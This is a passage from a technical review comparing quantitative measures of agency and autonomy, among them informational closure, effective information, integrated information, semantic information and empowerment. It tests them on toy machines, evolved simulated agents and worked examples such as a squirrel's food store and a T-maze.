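Closure rose during training, while the autonomy scores fell as the agent approached the best policy. With the more durable food, the information unique to the agent ended at 0. Ingel and colleagues explain that the best policies are more restrictive and leave less room for autonomy. They doubt that closure rose because the agent had built a model of its environment. A more likely reason is that the agent's destination increasingly matched the position of the food.

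So the agent scored lower on autonomy as it became better at the task. This makes sense if autonomy means independence, because the location of the food determines what a successful agent does. Similarly, in Babcock and McShea's example, a wandering bacterium has more agency than one that swims towards food. But the result is awkward for anyone who wants the score to track agency in the ordinary sense. It also depends a good deal on how the internal state is defined. When Ingel and colleagues chose the starting states at random instead of fixing them, the scores changed considerably, at least in the first half of training.

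In their other experiment, the agent had a real memory. It had to match each symbol in a repeating pattern of 2, 1, 1. On each pass, the whole pattern was either visible or hidden. The agent could copy a visible pattern but needed its memory to match a hidden one. The memory was part of a neural network, and Ingel and colleagues sorted its values into 15 bins to calculate the scores. They trained 30 agents at each of 11 probabilities of hiding the pattern, from 0 to 1.

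With the pattern hidden 90% of the time, one agent began with about two thirds of its answers right, a score it could get by always choosing 1, and ended close to perfect. The information its memory shared with the environment rose along with its success.

When the pattern was hidden more than half the time, agents also relied more on their own past. A_1 made up most of the total information about their next memory state, compared with only a small part in agents that could usually see the pattern. A_1 itself, measured in bits, fell as the pattern was hidden more often, but the total fell faster, so A_1's share rose. Comparing the agents by bits alone would therefore have ranked the less independent ones as more autonomous.

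Ingel and colleagues then tested how the agents handled disturbance by replacing a symbol with the wrong one 20% of the time when the pattern was visible. Among agents trained with the pattern mostly hidden, those with more unique information in their own state tended to cope better. This is the best evidence in the study that the quantity measures something real, because it predicted behaviour in conditions where nobody had measured it. There was no such relation when the pattern was changed to 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and continued the old one when they could not.

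### Coercion by the environment

A_m averages over a long record, but a system might determine its own next state at some moments and not at others. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, compares how strongly the environment coerces a system at each step with how much power the system has over its own next state.

The method uses two probability distributions over a system's next state. The first holds the environment fixed and lets the system's own state vary. If many next states remain possible, the environment only weakly constrains the system. The second holds the system's state fixed and lets the environment vary. If the system still ends up in only one or two states, it largely determines its own next state. In the ideal case, both conditions hold.

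The preprint's examples come from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and follow fixed rules. Each cell has eight neighbours, whose states can combine in 256 ways. If exactly three neighbours are alive, the cell will be alive at the next step. If exactly two are alive, it stays as it is. In every other case it will be dead. The cell's own state therefore affects its next state in only 28 of the 256 combinations, those with two living neighbours. In the other 228, the environment alone determines the cell's next state.

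Larger patterns did little better. The preprint reports a simulation of every possible environment for several of these still-small patterns, with between 2²⁰ and 2²⁴ cases each. One ordinary step of the glider, a pattern that moves across the grid, could occur in 32,800 cases, and another starting pattern could have led to a different result in only 32 of them. Just one transition, from a pattern called tetrisL to a row of three cells, met the preprint's standard for self-determination. That finding needs checking because the inequality printed for it is the reverse of what the argument requires.

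This approach is closer to A_m than it looks. Averaged over the same set of situations, the entropy of the next state given the environment minus its entropy given the system equals A_1 minus the information flow. If the cell is alive or dead with equal probability and all 256 arrangements are equally likely, A_1 is about 0.11 bits and the flow is about 0.84 bits, so the environment determines much more of the cell's next state than the cell does. For the parity machine, both quantities are 1 bit and the difference is zero. For the delay line, A_1 exceeds the flow by 18 bits, so this approach has the same trouble with stored inputs as A_m.

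A light switch that nobody touches would meet this standard perfectly, because the environment permits either position and the switch's own state determines which one comes next. The preprint describes self-determination as necessary but not sufficient for agency, and says that its preference for a narrow range of next states may be wrong for more complex systems. It also notes a conflict with the everyday idea of agency, since a system whose state automatically determined every next step would have nothing to decide.

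## Causal measures, and a test of all the measures on evolved agents

Someone who only watches the machine that writes its one stored bit on a wall cannot tell whether the bit controls the writing or the writing controls the bit. An investigator can find out by flipping the bit to see whether the writing changes, then repainting the wall to see whether the bit changes.

Observational measures use the states a system passes through while it runs, whereas causal measures use its responses when an investigator puts it into chosen states. The two can support opposite conclusions. For example, seeing that a thermostat has switched the heating on suggests that the room is cold, but switching the heating on by hand should make the room warm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes p(B | A) for the probability of B after observing A, and p(B | do(A)) for its probability after bringing A about.

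Recordings also leave out anything a system could do but did not do while it was being recorded. If every input to the delay line is 1, the line's predictive information is 0, although each cell would pass on a 0 if one arrived. Albantakis points out that a score taken from recordings depends on the task the agent was performing, so it is not a property of the agent alone.

Interfering takes a lot of work, however, because a network of n on/off units has 2ⁿ states to try. Someone who knows the rule that each unit follows can calculate the responses instead of producing them, but the number of states stays the same. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, which would give its nervous system about 10⁹¹ states if each cell were simply on or off.

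### Effective information in a two-unit network

*Effective information* is the causal counterpart of predictive information. An investigator sets the system into each of its possible states equally often and notes which state follows. The effective information, EI, is the mutual information between the state the investigator set and the next state:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state set)

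In *What Caused What?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019) use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two units, and each receives signals from both. One is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one unit was on, and the other is an AND gate, which turns on only if both were.

| State set (OR, AND) | Next state |
| --- | --- |
| 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 |

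Nothing in the network is random, so the second term of the equation is 0. The next state is 00 a quarter of the time, 10 half the time and 11 a quarter of the time. The effective information is therefore the entropy of that distribution, 1.5 bits. The maximum for a two-unit network is 2 bits, and this one falls half a bit short because two states lead to 10.

Someone who only watched the network would learn very little of this. After one step it is in state 00, 10 or 11 and stays there, so the record of a single run shows no change and the predictive information is 0.

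*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) splits the score into two factors, size and effectiveness. Size is the number of bits needed to label all the states. Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is 1 if every state has only one successor, and degeneracy rises from 0 towards 1 as more states share a successor. The OR/AND network has a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0.25, so its effectiveness is 0.75. Its size is 2 bits, so the product is again 1.5.

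Hoel counts it as a merit that larger systems can score higher. A dimmer with 256 settings, each with its own brightness, scores 8 bits, while a light switch scores 1. That may be right for causal influence, but for agency it raises the optical fibre problem again. With the input held fixed, the delay line has an effective information of 19 bits and the parity machine has 1 bit. The thermostat with ten years of unused readings would score far higher than both.

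### Which states to try, and in how much detail

Effective information gives every state equal weight, including states that the system would never reach on its own. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) defends this because it treats all interventions equally, and argues that observed frequencies alone would usually fail to capture causation. For their own causal measure, Bertschinger and colleagues instead set the system into each state as often as that state would normally occur. For a delay line that receives only ones, equal weights give 19 bits, which describes what the machine could do across all its states, while normal frequencies give 0, which describes what it could do in the states it normally reaches.

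Effective information also depends on the level of detail at which a system is described. Consider a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it always returns to the eighth. Its effective information is about half a bit. If the investigator treats the first seven as a single state, the system has two states, each of which leads only to itself, and its effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain *causal emergence* and argues that the coarser description captures the system's causal structure better.

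The gain depends on the weights, because the coarser description raises the weight of the eighth state from one eighth to one half. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) discusses a similar objection by Scott Aaronson, that with observed frequencies the coarser description never has the higher mutual information. The paper concedes this for the average over all transitions but finds that individual transitions can still show a gain. However that dispute is settled, two investigators who agree on every fact about a system can give it different scores. The complaint of Abel and colleagues that judgements of agency depend on a chosen frame therefore applies to causal measures too.

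### Integrated information

Suppose a box contains two parity machines with separate inputs. Its self-determination score, A_4, is 2 bits, the sum of the two machines' scores, even though the machines don't interact. *Integrated information* is meant to detect such cases. It comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness first proposed by Giulio Tononi, but researchers can use the measure without accepting the theory.

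The full calculation is long, but Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia outline it in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*. The investigator takes a group of units in their current state and works out how far this state narrows down what the system was doing one step earlier and what it will do one step later. They then divide the group into parts that no longer act together, choosing the division that loses the least information. The information lost in this division is the group's own integrated information, φ.

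After doing this for every group, the investigator has a complete list of the constraints that the system places on itself. They then cut the influence of one part of the system on the rest, again choosing the cut that does the least damage:

Φ = min D(C, C_cut)

C is the list of constraints in the intact system, C_cut is the list after the cut, and D is the distance between them. Φ depends on the system's current state, so researchers usually average it over the states the system visits.

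In a feed-forward network, signals travel from input to output and never return. Φ is always 0 for such a network because each cut removes influence in only one direction, and cutting the influence of later units on earlier ones changes nothing, since there was none. An optical fibre, a chain of officers passing an order down to a soldier, and AlphaGo's policy network therefore all score 0. Loops are necessary for a positive score but don't guarantee one. Φ can differ between networks that behave identically, since an engineer can unfold a network with loops into a feed-forward one.

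### What caused a particular action

Effective information summarises how a system would respond across all its states. Albantakis and colleagues developed an account of *actual causation* to determine instead how far one particular action came from within the agent.

Suppose the OR/AND network was in state 10 and is now in state 10 again, and we want to find what caused the OR unit to be on now. Three of the four possible earlier states would have turned it on, and it was already on in two of those three. Knowing that it is on now therefore raises the probability that it was on before from 1/2 to 2/3. The strength of the causal link is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is 0.415 bits. The actual cause is the earlier state of whichever set of units gives the greatest strength. The earlier state of both units together also gives 0.415 bits, but ties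 go to the smaller set, so the actual cause is the earlier state of the OR unit alone.

Several units together can have a cause of their own. Given the present state of both units, the earlier state 10 has a probability of 1/2, whereas treating the units separately would give 4/9. This adds another link with a strength of 0.17 bits.

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, applied the method to simulated agents that catch some falling blocks and avoid others. A small network controls each agent. Its *hidden units* lie between the sensors and the motors, so they hold the agent's internal state. At one time step, a sensor and a hidden unit in one agent together caused a motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.415 bits, and Juel and colleagues credited half of this to each. The agent's other sensor was also connected to that motor but played no part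 in this action, although it contributed to a later one, so a wiring diagram would not have shown which sensor helped cause which action.

Some of these agents evolved with two sensors, some with only one, and some with two sensors but a harder rule about which blocks to catch. In the agents with one sensor, a larger share of the direct causes of actions lay in hidden units, which makes sense because such an agent has to make up for what it can't see at once. But under the harder rule, the hidden units contributed less strongly than under the easy rule. A more demanding task therefore did not always make actions depend more on the agent's internal states.

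The internal share can be misleading when a hidden unit only relays a signal. The direct cause of the delay line's output is its oldest stored bit, so the internal share is 100%, even though that bit came from outside 20 steps earlier. Juel and colleagues also traced the causes of causes up to 15 steps back, which would still be too few to reach the delay line's outside input.

The simplest version of each toy machine gets these scores, with the input held fixed for effective information:

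| Machine | Effective information | Φ | Internal share of the output's direct causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | none |
| Parity machine | 1 bit | 0 | half |
| Delay line | 19 bits | 0 | all |
| Coin flipper | 0 | 0 | no cause to divide |

The parity machine's input and stored bit affect its output only in combination, so each gets half the credit. Its Φ is 0 because a single unit can store its bit, and Albantakis assigns 0 to any network without at least two hidden units connected in a loop. Under Φ, the delay line no longer scores highest, but the parity machine scores the same as the copier.

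### Ninety-seven agents that follow a path

The toy machines show that the measures can disagree. Albantakis tested how much they disagree on agents that evolved in a simulation. Each agent was a network of on/off units with four or five sensors, at most four hidden units, and three motor units. Mutation and selection determined how the units were connected and what logical rule each followed, so agents could evolve very different designs for the same task.

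An agent had to follow a path with 45-degree turns, where a symbol at each turn indicated left or right. It gained credit for every location it visited on the path and for any time left over, and lost a quarter of a point for each step off the path. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Meaning of the symbols | Generations | Agents that completed every path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed symbols | the same two symbols always mean left and right | 50,000 | 50 of 50 |
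| Two changing symbols | assigned at random in each trial | 150,000 | 31 of 50 |
| Four changing symbols | assigned at random in each trial | 150,000 | 16 of 50 |

Evolution could build the meaning of fixed symbols into the wiring, but when the symbols changed, an agent had to find out what they meant and remember it, or use a slower strategy that required neither.

Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times in each condition, took one agent from the end of each run, and analysed the 97 that completed every path. All 97 also completed two paths they had not evolved on. Agents with fixed symbols used 1.9 hidden units on average, and agents in each of the other conditions used 3.4. In every condition, some agents had loops between hidden units, and others had no loops except units that fed back into themselves.

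### What the scores tracked

Albantakis calculated observational A_4 using the last four sensor readings in place of the environment. It was close to 0 bits in agents with fixed symbols and about 1 bit in agents with changing symbols. Agents in the same condition got almost the same score, whatever their design.

With two changing symbols, the bit is probably the memory of which one means left. Albantakis suspects that this bit, like the delay line's stored inputs, might disappear from the score if the calculation covered more past readings. Having four symbols did not necessarily mean that agents needed more memory and would score higher. None of the successful agents in that condition used both of the sensors that distinguish the symbols, and two used neither and navigated without the symbols. Observational A_4 was therefore a good guide to whether the task required memory but a poor guide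 to how successful agents differed.

Albantakis calculated the causal version of A_4 by giving equal weight to every state of the network and its sensors. It varied widely within each condition, but agents with changing symbols still scored higher on average. Its correlation with the observational version was 0.70. Its correlation with effective information was 0.93, so reporting both would add little.

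The internal share of the motors' direct causes also varied widely, and it did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One agent with fixed symbols had a high internal share but a low causal A_4 and a Φ of 0. This could happen if hidden units mostly relay what the sensors have just registered, because they would then directly cause the movement but have little influence over their own next state. Another agent from the same condition had a low internal share and an intermediate causal A_4.

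Φ was 0 in all agents without loops between hidden units, and its average was highest in agents with two changing symbols. Φ showed no clear correlation with the measures of informational closure, although both are meant to capture how far a system is distinct from its environment.

Albantakis also applied Lempel-Ziv compression, comparing the number of phrases in each record with the number in shuffled copies of it. In recordings of agents performing the task, those with two changing symbols had the least complex activity. When Albantakis put the networks into every possible state while holding the sensors fixed, the ranking of the conditions reversed, and the same agents had the most complex activity. According to Albantakis, the environment supplies nearly all the variety in the activity of agents with fixed symbols, whereas the other agents are capable of more varied activity than the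 task brings out. This is a concern for investigators who estimate complexity from recordings, as they usually must with animals.

Two observational measures varied with how the agents were built, so the measures do not divide cleanly into observational ones that track the task and causal ones that track the build. In every condition, the highest values of predictive information came from agents with loops. Multi-information, which is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole network, was also higher in agents with larger loops. However, observational A_4 did not detect differences between agents that its causal version, the internal share and Φ all detected.

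Some of those differences may have been visible in the agents' behaviour. The agents completed the same paths, but Albantakis attributes the spread in internal share to differences in strategy as well as design. An agent that tests a symbol by turning and correcting itself behaves differently from one that goes straight to the right answer. The experiment compares agents that succeed equally but don't necessarily behave identically, so we can't tell how much of the spread would remain if their behaviour matched exactly.

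The test also can't show which measure is right, because there is no independent standard for which of the 97 agents had the most agency. If two measures don't correlate, one of them may be faulty, or they may measure different things. Albantakis takes the second view and distinguishes self-determination, closure from the environment, and the extent to which actions come from internal mechanisms. One agent, with two changing symbols, scored high on a causal measure of each of the three.

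The networks were also very small, with only four hidden units, so a single loop could make up most of a network. Their wiring stayed fixed throughout each agent's life, so the agents could remember but could not learn by changing their connections. No one knows whether the same measures would diverge in a network of thousands of units, and this is hard to test because the causal calculations take so much computation.

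### A boundary that moves

Albantakis knew which units belonged to each agent. In principle, an investigator could also use Φ to find the boundary, by calculating it for every set of units, inside and outside the supposed agent, and treating the set with the highest Φ as the system. This would partly answer the objection that the observer chooses the boundary.

Aguilera and colleagues tried this on a model with three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor, and the motor affects the environment. The strength of a connection from the motor back to the sensor determines how far the agent can influence what it senses. When that connection was strong, the sensor and motor together had a higher Φ than all three units, so the boundary lay around the agent. When it was weak, the whole system had the higher Φ and there was no separate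 agent. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary shifted back and forth as the system's state changed.

They took this shifting as a sign of agency, because an agent in the sense of Barandiaran and colleagues sometimes alters its coupling with its environment. Let ΔΦ be the agent's Φ minus the Φ of agent and environment together. Their measure is

A = average of |ΔΦ| − |average of ΔΦ|

If ΔΦ is always 0.1, both terms are 0.1 and A is 0. If it is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the first term is 0.1, the second is 0, and A is 0.1.

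To test the measure, Aguilera and colleagues evolved agents that had to stay in whichever of two squares was lit. The light switched squares at random, about once every 32 steps. They repeated this for 36 strengths of the connection between agent and environment, and calculated A for the 20 best agents at each. At most strengths, most of these agents scored 0, so the task did not require agency in this sense. Most scored above 0 only at a strength of about 1. They speculate that the task was possible there but not trivial, since the agent had to filter a noisy signal with few resources.

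The measure has a drawback as a scale of agency, because an agent that always remained distinct from its environment would score 0, the same as one that always merged with it. It also doesn't account for whether the shifts benefit the agent, which the condition about norms in the 2009 definition was meant to cover. A noisy system that happened to be near the transition would score well without regulating anything.

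### Integration while learning

None of the evolved agents learned a task during its lifetime, but the agents that Langer and Ay studied in *Outsourcing Control Requires Control Complexity* did. Each of these was a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to learn not to touch the walls of a racetrack. Its controller had two on/off units. Langer and Ay measured how much each unit's next state depended on the other unit's previous state, once its own previous state and the latest sensor readings were known. This quantity is simpler than Φ but serves a similar purpose.

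An agent that touched a wall usually got stuck, so its success was measured as the share of 20,000 steps during which it was not stuck. Langer and Ay called the best third of the agents successful, which put the threshold at only 16.8%. In these agents, integration between the two units rose for about 400 steps and then fell to between 0.05 and 0.15, while in the unsuccessful agents it stayed at about 0.3 to 0.38.

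To test whether the decline meant that integration was useless, Langer and Ay also trained agents without connections between the two units. On average these agents were free of the walls for 8.01% of the steps, compared with 7.95% for agents that moved at random and 15.21% for agents with the connections. The few that succeeded without the connections predicted their next sensor readings in a more complex way, which suggests that learning required the agent to combine information somewhere, but not necessarily between those two units.

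When Langer and Ay gave the agents direct access to an accurate model of their surroundings, removing the connections made almost no difference to average success, which was 33.83% with the connections and 33.69% without. Integration therefore seems to have helped the agents learn how their world behaves, and once they had learned this, they could rely more on the interaction between body and environment. Langer and Ay (2021) had already found, in *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, that integration was lower where this interaction contributed more.

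At the end of training, ranking the agents by integration would put those that failed above those that succeeded. Ingel and colleagues' agents also lost autonomy as they approached the best policy. Langer and Ay give the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle, who has to discover that going faster makes balancing easier. Few people would think the child less of an agent once riding has become easy, so a single measurement taken after a system has learned a skill can badly underestimate its agency.

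## Counting only the internal states that serve survival or control

A child who has mastered riding a bicycle may have less internal activity than a beginner, yet rides better. This suggests scoring a system by how much of its internal activity helps it survive or control things, rather than by the total. A bird's memory of where it hid its food would count, because the bird might starve without it, but the thermostat's ten years of stored readings would not, because the thermostat never uses them.

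Researchers have built such measures on two kinds of usefulness, survival and control over what happens next.

### Scrambling what a system knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define *semantic information* as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to keep existing. They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of this information.

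To measure it, an investigator chooses a system, an environment, a period of time and a *viability function*, which gives a number for how well the system is persisting at the end of that period. The investigator then compares what normally happens with what happens after scrambling, which breaks the link between system and environment but leaves each otherwise unchanged. If p(x, y) is the probability that the system starts in state x and the environment in state y, a full scramble replaces p(x, y) with p(x)p(y).

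In practice, this means swapping systems between environments and measuring how much their viability falls. That fall is the value of the information. Rocks moved to one another's fields are no more likely to crumble within a year, and hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean will be about as strong an hour later. But if birds that have hidden their food are moved to one another's forests, many more of them will die within the year, because their memories no longer match their surroundings.

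A full scramble shows that some of the information mattered, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that knows which of two places holds its food and also has 1,000 bits of information that make no difference to it. To separate the 1 bit from the 1,000, the investigator tries partial scrambles, which blur some distinctions between states of the environment and keep others. The semantic information is the least information that a scramble can leave without changing viability:

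S = min I_φ(X; Y), over all scrambles φ for which V_φ = V

X is the state of the system, and Y is the state of the environment. V is normal viability, and V_φ is viability after scramble φ.

This example uses invented numbers. A squirrel has hidden its winter store in one of four hollows, A, B, C or D, each equally likely. It remembers which one (2 bits of information) and whether each of three stones near its nest is grey or white (another 3 bits). A and B are so close together that a squirrel that goes to one will also search the other. C and D are each far from every other hollow, and the squirrel has time for only one trip. The viability function is the squirrel's chance of surviving the winter, which is 90% if it finds the store and 10% if it doesn't.

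| What the squirrel still knows after the scramble | Information left | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hollow and the stones | 5 bits | 90% |
| The hollow | 2 bits | 90% |
| Whether the store is in A or B, in C, or in D | 1.5 bits | 90% |
| Whether the store is in A or B, or in C or D | 1 bit | 70% |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 40% |

After a full scramble, the squirrel finds its store with probability ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼ = 0.375, which gives it a 40% chance of survival. The information raises that chance by 50 percentage points. But the squirrel can lose its information about the colours of the stones and the difference between A and B without becoming less likely to survive, so only 1.5 of its 5 bits are semantic.

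Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a similar agent, which started in the middle of a row of five places and knew exactly which one held food. That knowledge was 2.32 bits of information, but only about 1.37 were semantic. The agent could eat from the three middle places without moving, so it didn't need to tell them apart.

The squirrel has its information from the start, but a bacterium swimming towards food has to keep collecting more. For cases like the bacterium, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the flow of information from the environment into the system instead of the initial correlations between the two. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies this version to a simulated forager with a sensor. Each additional bit of information affected how well the forager persisted up to a certain threshold, above which more information made no difference.

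### What the scramble leaves out

Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy as their viability function, so a system counts as persisting well if its state remains predictable. They reason that a living thing can survive in only a tiny fraction of its possible states, so a system whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be in one of them.

By this standard, all four toy machines score 0, because replacing their random inputs with other random inputs leaves their states as uncertain as before. As when we count only the information that helps prediction, the delay line no longer scores highest, but the parity machine still scores no higher than the copier, which seems fair if neither has anything to lose.

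The score is less convincing for systems that can die. It counts information that harms survival as well as information that helps it, so a bacterium that detects food and swims away from it can have as much semantic information as one that swims towards it. The value of the information would distinguish the two, since it is negative for the bacterium that swims away. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether value, amount or some other quantity is the best guide to agency.

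The score also depends heavily on the surroundings. If someone takes the squirrel indoors and feeds it all winter, its memory of the hollow no longer affects its survival, so its semantic information falls to 0 even though nothing in its brain has changed. Semantic information therefore describes how much a system depends on what it knows in a particular environment, not how capable it is.

Useful information can also be simple. Suppose one bird memorises 1,000 unrelated hiding places, while another hides its food by a rule and works out the places when needed. If both need all their food to survive, the first bird has far more semantic information, even though the second does more with what it remembers.

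### Empowerment

Control is the basis of *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced organisms that behave as if they were seeking options, since being prepared usually helps them survive.

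Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what it senses afterwards:

E = max I(A_t; S_{t+1}), over all probability distributions p(a) of the action

A_t is the action at step t, and S_{t+1} is what the system senses at the next step. The formula also works for a sequence of actions. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the system can bring about.

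Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and can tell the four resulting cells apart. Its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the cells look the same to it, its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, because empowerment counts only control that the agent can perceive.

Two agents in the same position on this grid both have an empowerment of 2 bits, even if one has planned a route and always moves north from there while the other picks a direction at random. This is because empowerment is the maximum over every possible way of choosing an action, however the agent actually chooses. A score based on their actual choices would be worse. The planner would score 0 because its action never varies, and the random mover would score 2 bits.

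Empowerment therefore measures opportunity, not inner sophistication. A thermostat that can bring a room to any of 16 temperatures it can distinguish has 4 bits of empowerment over an evening, twice as much as the planner has in one step. Connecting it to a more powerful boiler could raise its score. A person in chains has very little empowerment, however well they can think. Kagan and colleagues would object to this, since they hold that a brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body cannot act.

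The four toy machines all have an empowerment of 0, because nothing they output affects their later inputs.

### Three levels of agency in a T-maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, nevertheless use empowerment to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects will reduce its uncertainty and lead to observations it prefers. Wilson and colleagues want a measure that researchers could apply to artificial intelligence.

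An agent has two moves in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent prefers cheese and dislikes shocks. It can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. It can't leave an arm after entering it, so its next observation will be the same whatever it does.

Wilson and colleagues calculated empowerment from the agent's beliefs about what it would observe after each action:

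| Point in the maze | What the agent expects to observe | Empowerment | Level of agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In an arm | the same thing after every action | 0 bits | zero |
| At the start | cheese or a shock after going left or right; one of two signs after visiting the cue | 1 bit | intermediate |
| At the cue | cheese in one arm, a shock in the other, and the sign again at the cue | 1.585 bits | high |

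At the start, going left and going right have the same expected results, so the agent effectively has two options. Once the cue shows which arm is which, the agent has three.

Using the agent's own beliefs partly answers the objection about planning and random movement, because the score now depends on something inside the agent. Visiting the cue changes the agent's knowledge but leaves the maze the same. Salge and colleagues report more generally that being able to distinguish more situations never lowers an agent's average empowerment. But beliefs can be false, and a gambler who is sure that each way of throwing a die produces a different number would have high empowerment by this method. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agent accurate beliefs.

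The larger weakness is that the three levels all belong to one agent at different points in the maze, with the same preferences and the same way of making decisions. It rises from intermediate to high agency by reading a sign, and drops to zero when it goes to eat the cheese. Wilson and colleagues suggest that regulators should rely on physical constraints to control systems with zero agency and on shaping preferences to control those with more, but a score that changes this quickly would be a poor guide to which kind of control a system needs.

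An agent that preferred to see the same thing twice would walk straight into a trap, while one that wanted cheese would visit the cue first. The change in empowerment over time might therefore reveal something about an agent's preferences or reasoning. Empowerment at a single moment does not reveal these, because it ignores how preferences limit the agent's choices. Wilson and colleagues point out that if the measure included these limits, the agent that wants cheese would always score 0, since it would never choose anything else.

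The result also depends on which observations count. In a common software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues had to simplify the maze to get three levels. They propose counting only observations that the agent has preferences about, which would make the measure depend on the agent's goals, something it was designed to avoid.

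### Predictability and agency gain

Two other proposals from 2026 measure how closely a system's actions are connected to their results. Hafez and colleagues, whose three conditions for agency a randomly switched heater can meet, also define *bi-predictability*:

P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

As before, S is the state on which the system acts, A its action and S′ the resulting state. P is high if S and A together predict S′ well and can also be inferred from S′. P cannot exceed ½.

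Hafez and colleagues measured a P of about 0.48 for the double pendulum and 0.33 for the programs that control a simulated running animal. They attribute the programs' lower value to their ability to choose. Some of the difference may come from how P is calculated. Its numerator cannot exceed H(S′), so if the state, action and result all have the same entropy, P cannot exceed ⅓, however the system behaves. A higher P doesn't indicate more agency, because that would mean the pendulum has more agency than the programs.

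P works better as a warning that something has gone wrong. In 168 trials, Hafez and colleagues disturbed the programs as they ran, for instance by changing gravity or adding noise to the programs' observations. An alarm based on P and three related quantities detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while an alarm based on the programs' rewards detected 44.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the first alarm, because any of its four quantities could set it off.

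They also apply their conditions for agency to language models, which they say have a choice because the models select words partly at random. A model with this randomness turned off would do the same internal computation but fail the conditions, like the chess program that always plays the same move.

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, asks how much it helps a system to know its own actions. Ye trained a small neural network to predict a four-channel signal, and the network's actions altered one of the channels. One predictor received the network's internal state and its latest action, and another received only the internal state. *Agency gain* is the second predictor's squared error minus the first's.

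Knowing the action removed 80.7% of the predictor's error when the network followed a trained policy, but 98.8% when its actions were random. Agency gain alone would therefore score random action higher, as mutual information did on the grid. Ye adds a test that stops giving the predictor the action. The predictor's error then rose about 17-fold with the trained policy and not at all with the untrained one. However, Ye explains that the untrained policy produced almost no action during the test, so the predictor lost little information. Policies stuck on a constant action could produce even larger rises in error, although knowing a constant action gives almost no advantage.

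Ye found that the network's predictions took its own actions into account, but a probe of its internal state detected only 12.3% of the moments when it had recently acted. Giving the network an extra input that recorded its recent actions raised this to 56.5%. A system can evidently use information about its own actions without keeping a record that an investigator can easily read.

Ye also argues that a network keeps a record of its actions only if the record helps it predict. Ye trained a network to register when it was acting, then removed the training signal and ran it for another 5,000 steps with all its weights frozen. A probe for this record was still 94.9% accurate if the network had controlled its own actions, but only 53.9% accurate if Ye had substituted similar actions from outside. This is not good evidence for counting only useful states, because a network with frozen weights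 cannot unlearn anything through disuse, so the drop needs another explanation. Most of the results also come from single runs on very simple signals.

### The need for a standard

Someone must define success before either survival or control can provide a score. Empowerment needs no goal, but its user still has to decide which results matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent is trying to control.

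*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which counting all results equally favours useless controls. A robot decides which of a person's controls will work. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under the first policy, the person can flip any of seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals, but cannot reach any goal. The person has eight options at each step, including doing nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories and the person's empowerment is 9 bits. Under the second policy, the switches do not work, but the person can reach any of the goals. There are only 13 distinguishable histories, so empowerment is about 3.70 bits. A robot maximising the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy.

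The second example also applies to many other measures based on mutual information. Suppose someone rewires a device so that every attempt by its user to reach one goal produces the result intended for another. An observer can infer the user's goal from the result just as well as before, so the mutual information between goal and result is unchanged. In a case with two goals, it is 0.9 bits both before and after the rewiring, but the user's success rate falls from 90% to 0. To detect the difference, an investigator has to know which result the user wanted.

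Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function in their method, but argue that survival is a less arbitrary standard than most, because a viability function applies to every physical system and an agent has to stay in existence to achieve almost any goal. The scientist also chooses the boundary, the time period and the starting conditions. They suggest choosing whichever of these give the highest score, which would make the choice systematic but would also rate each system under the conditions most favourable to it.

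Even survival is hard to define. If it is measured by negative entropy, a squirrel frozen in a block of ice counts as more viable than a living one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that this measure also doesn't account for identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They consider measuring survival by the probability that a system stays within its set of viable states, but for most organisms nobody can specify that set. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of a bacterium's atoms is alive.

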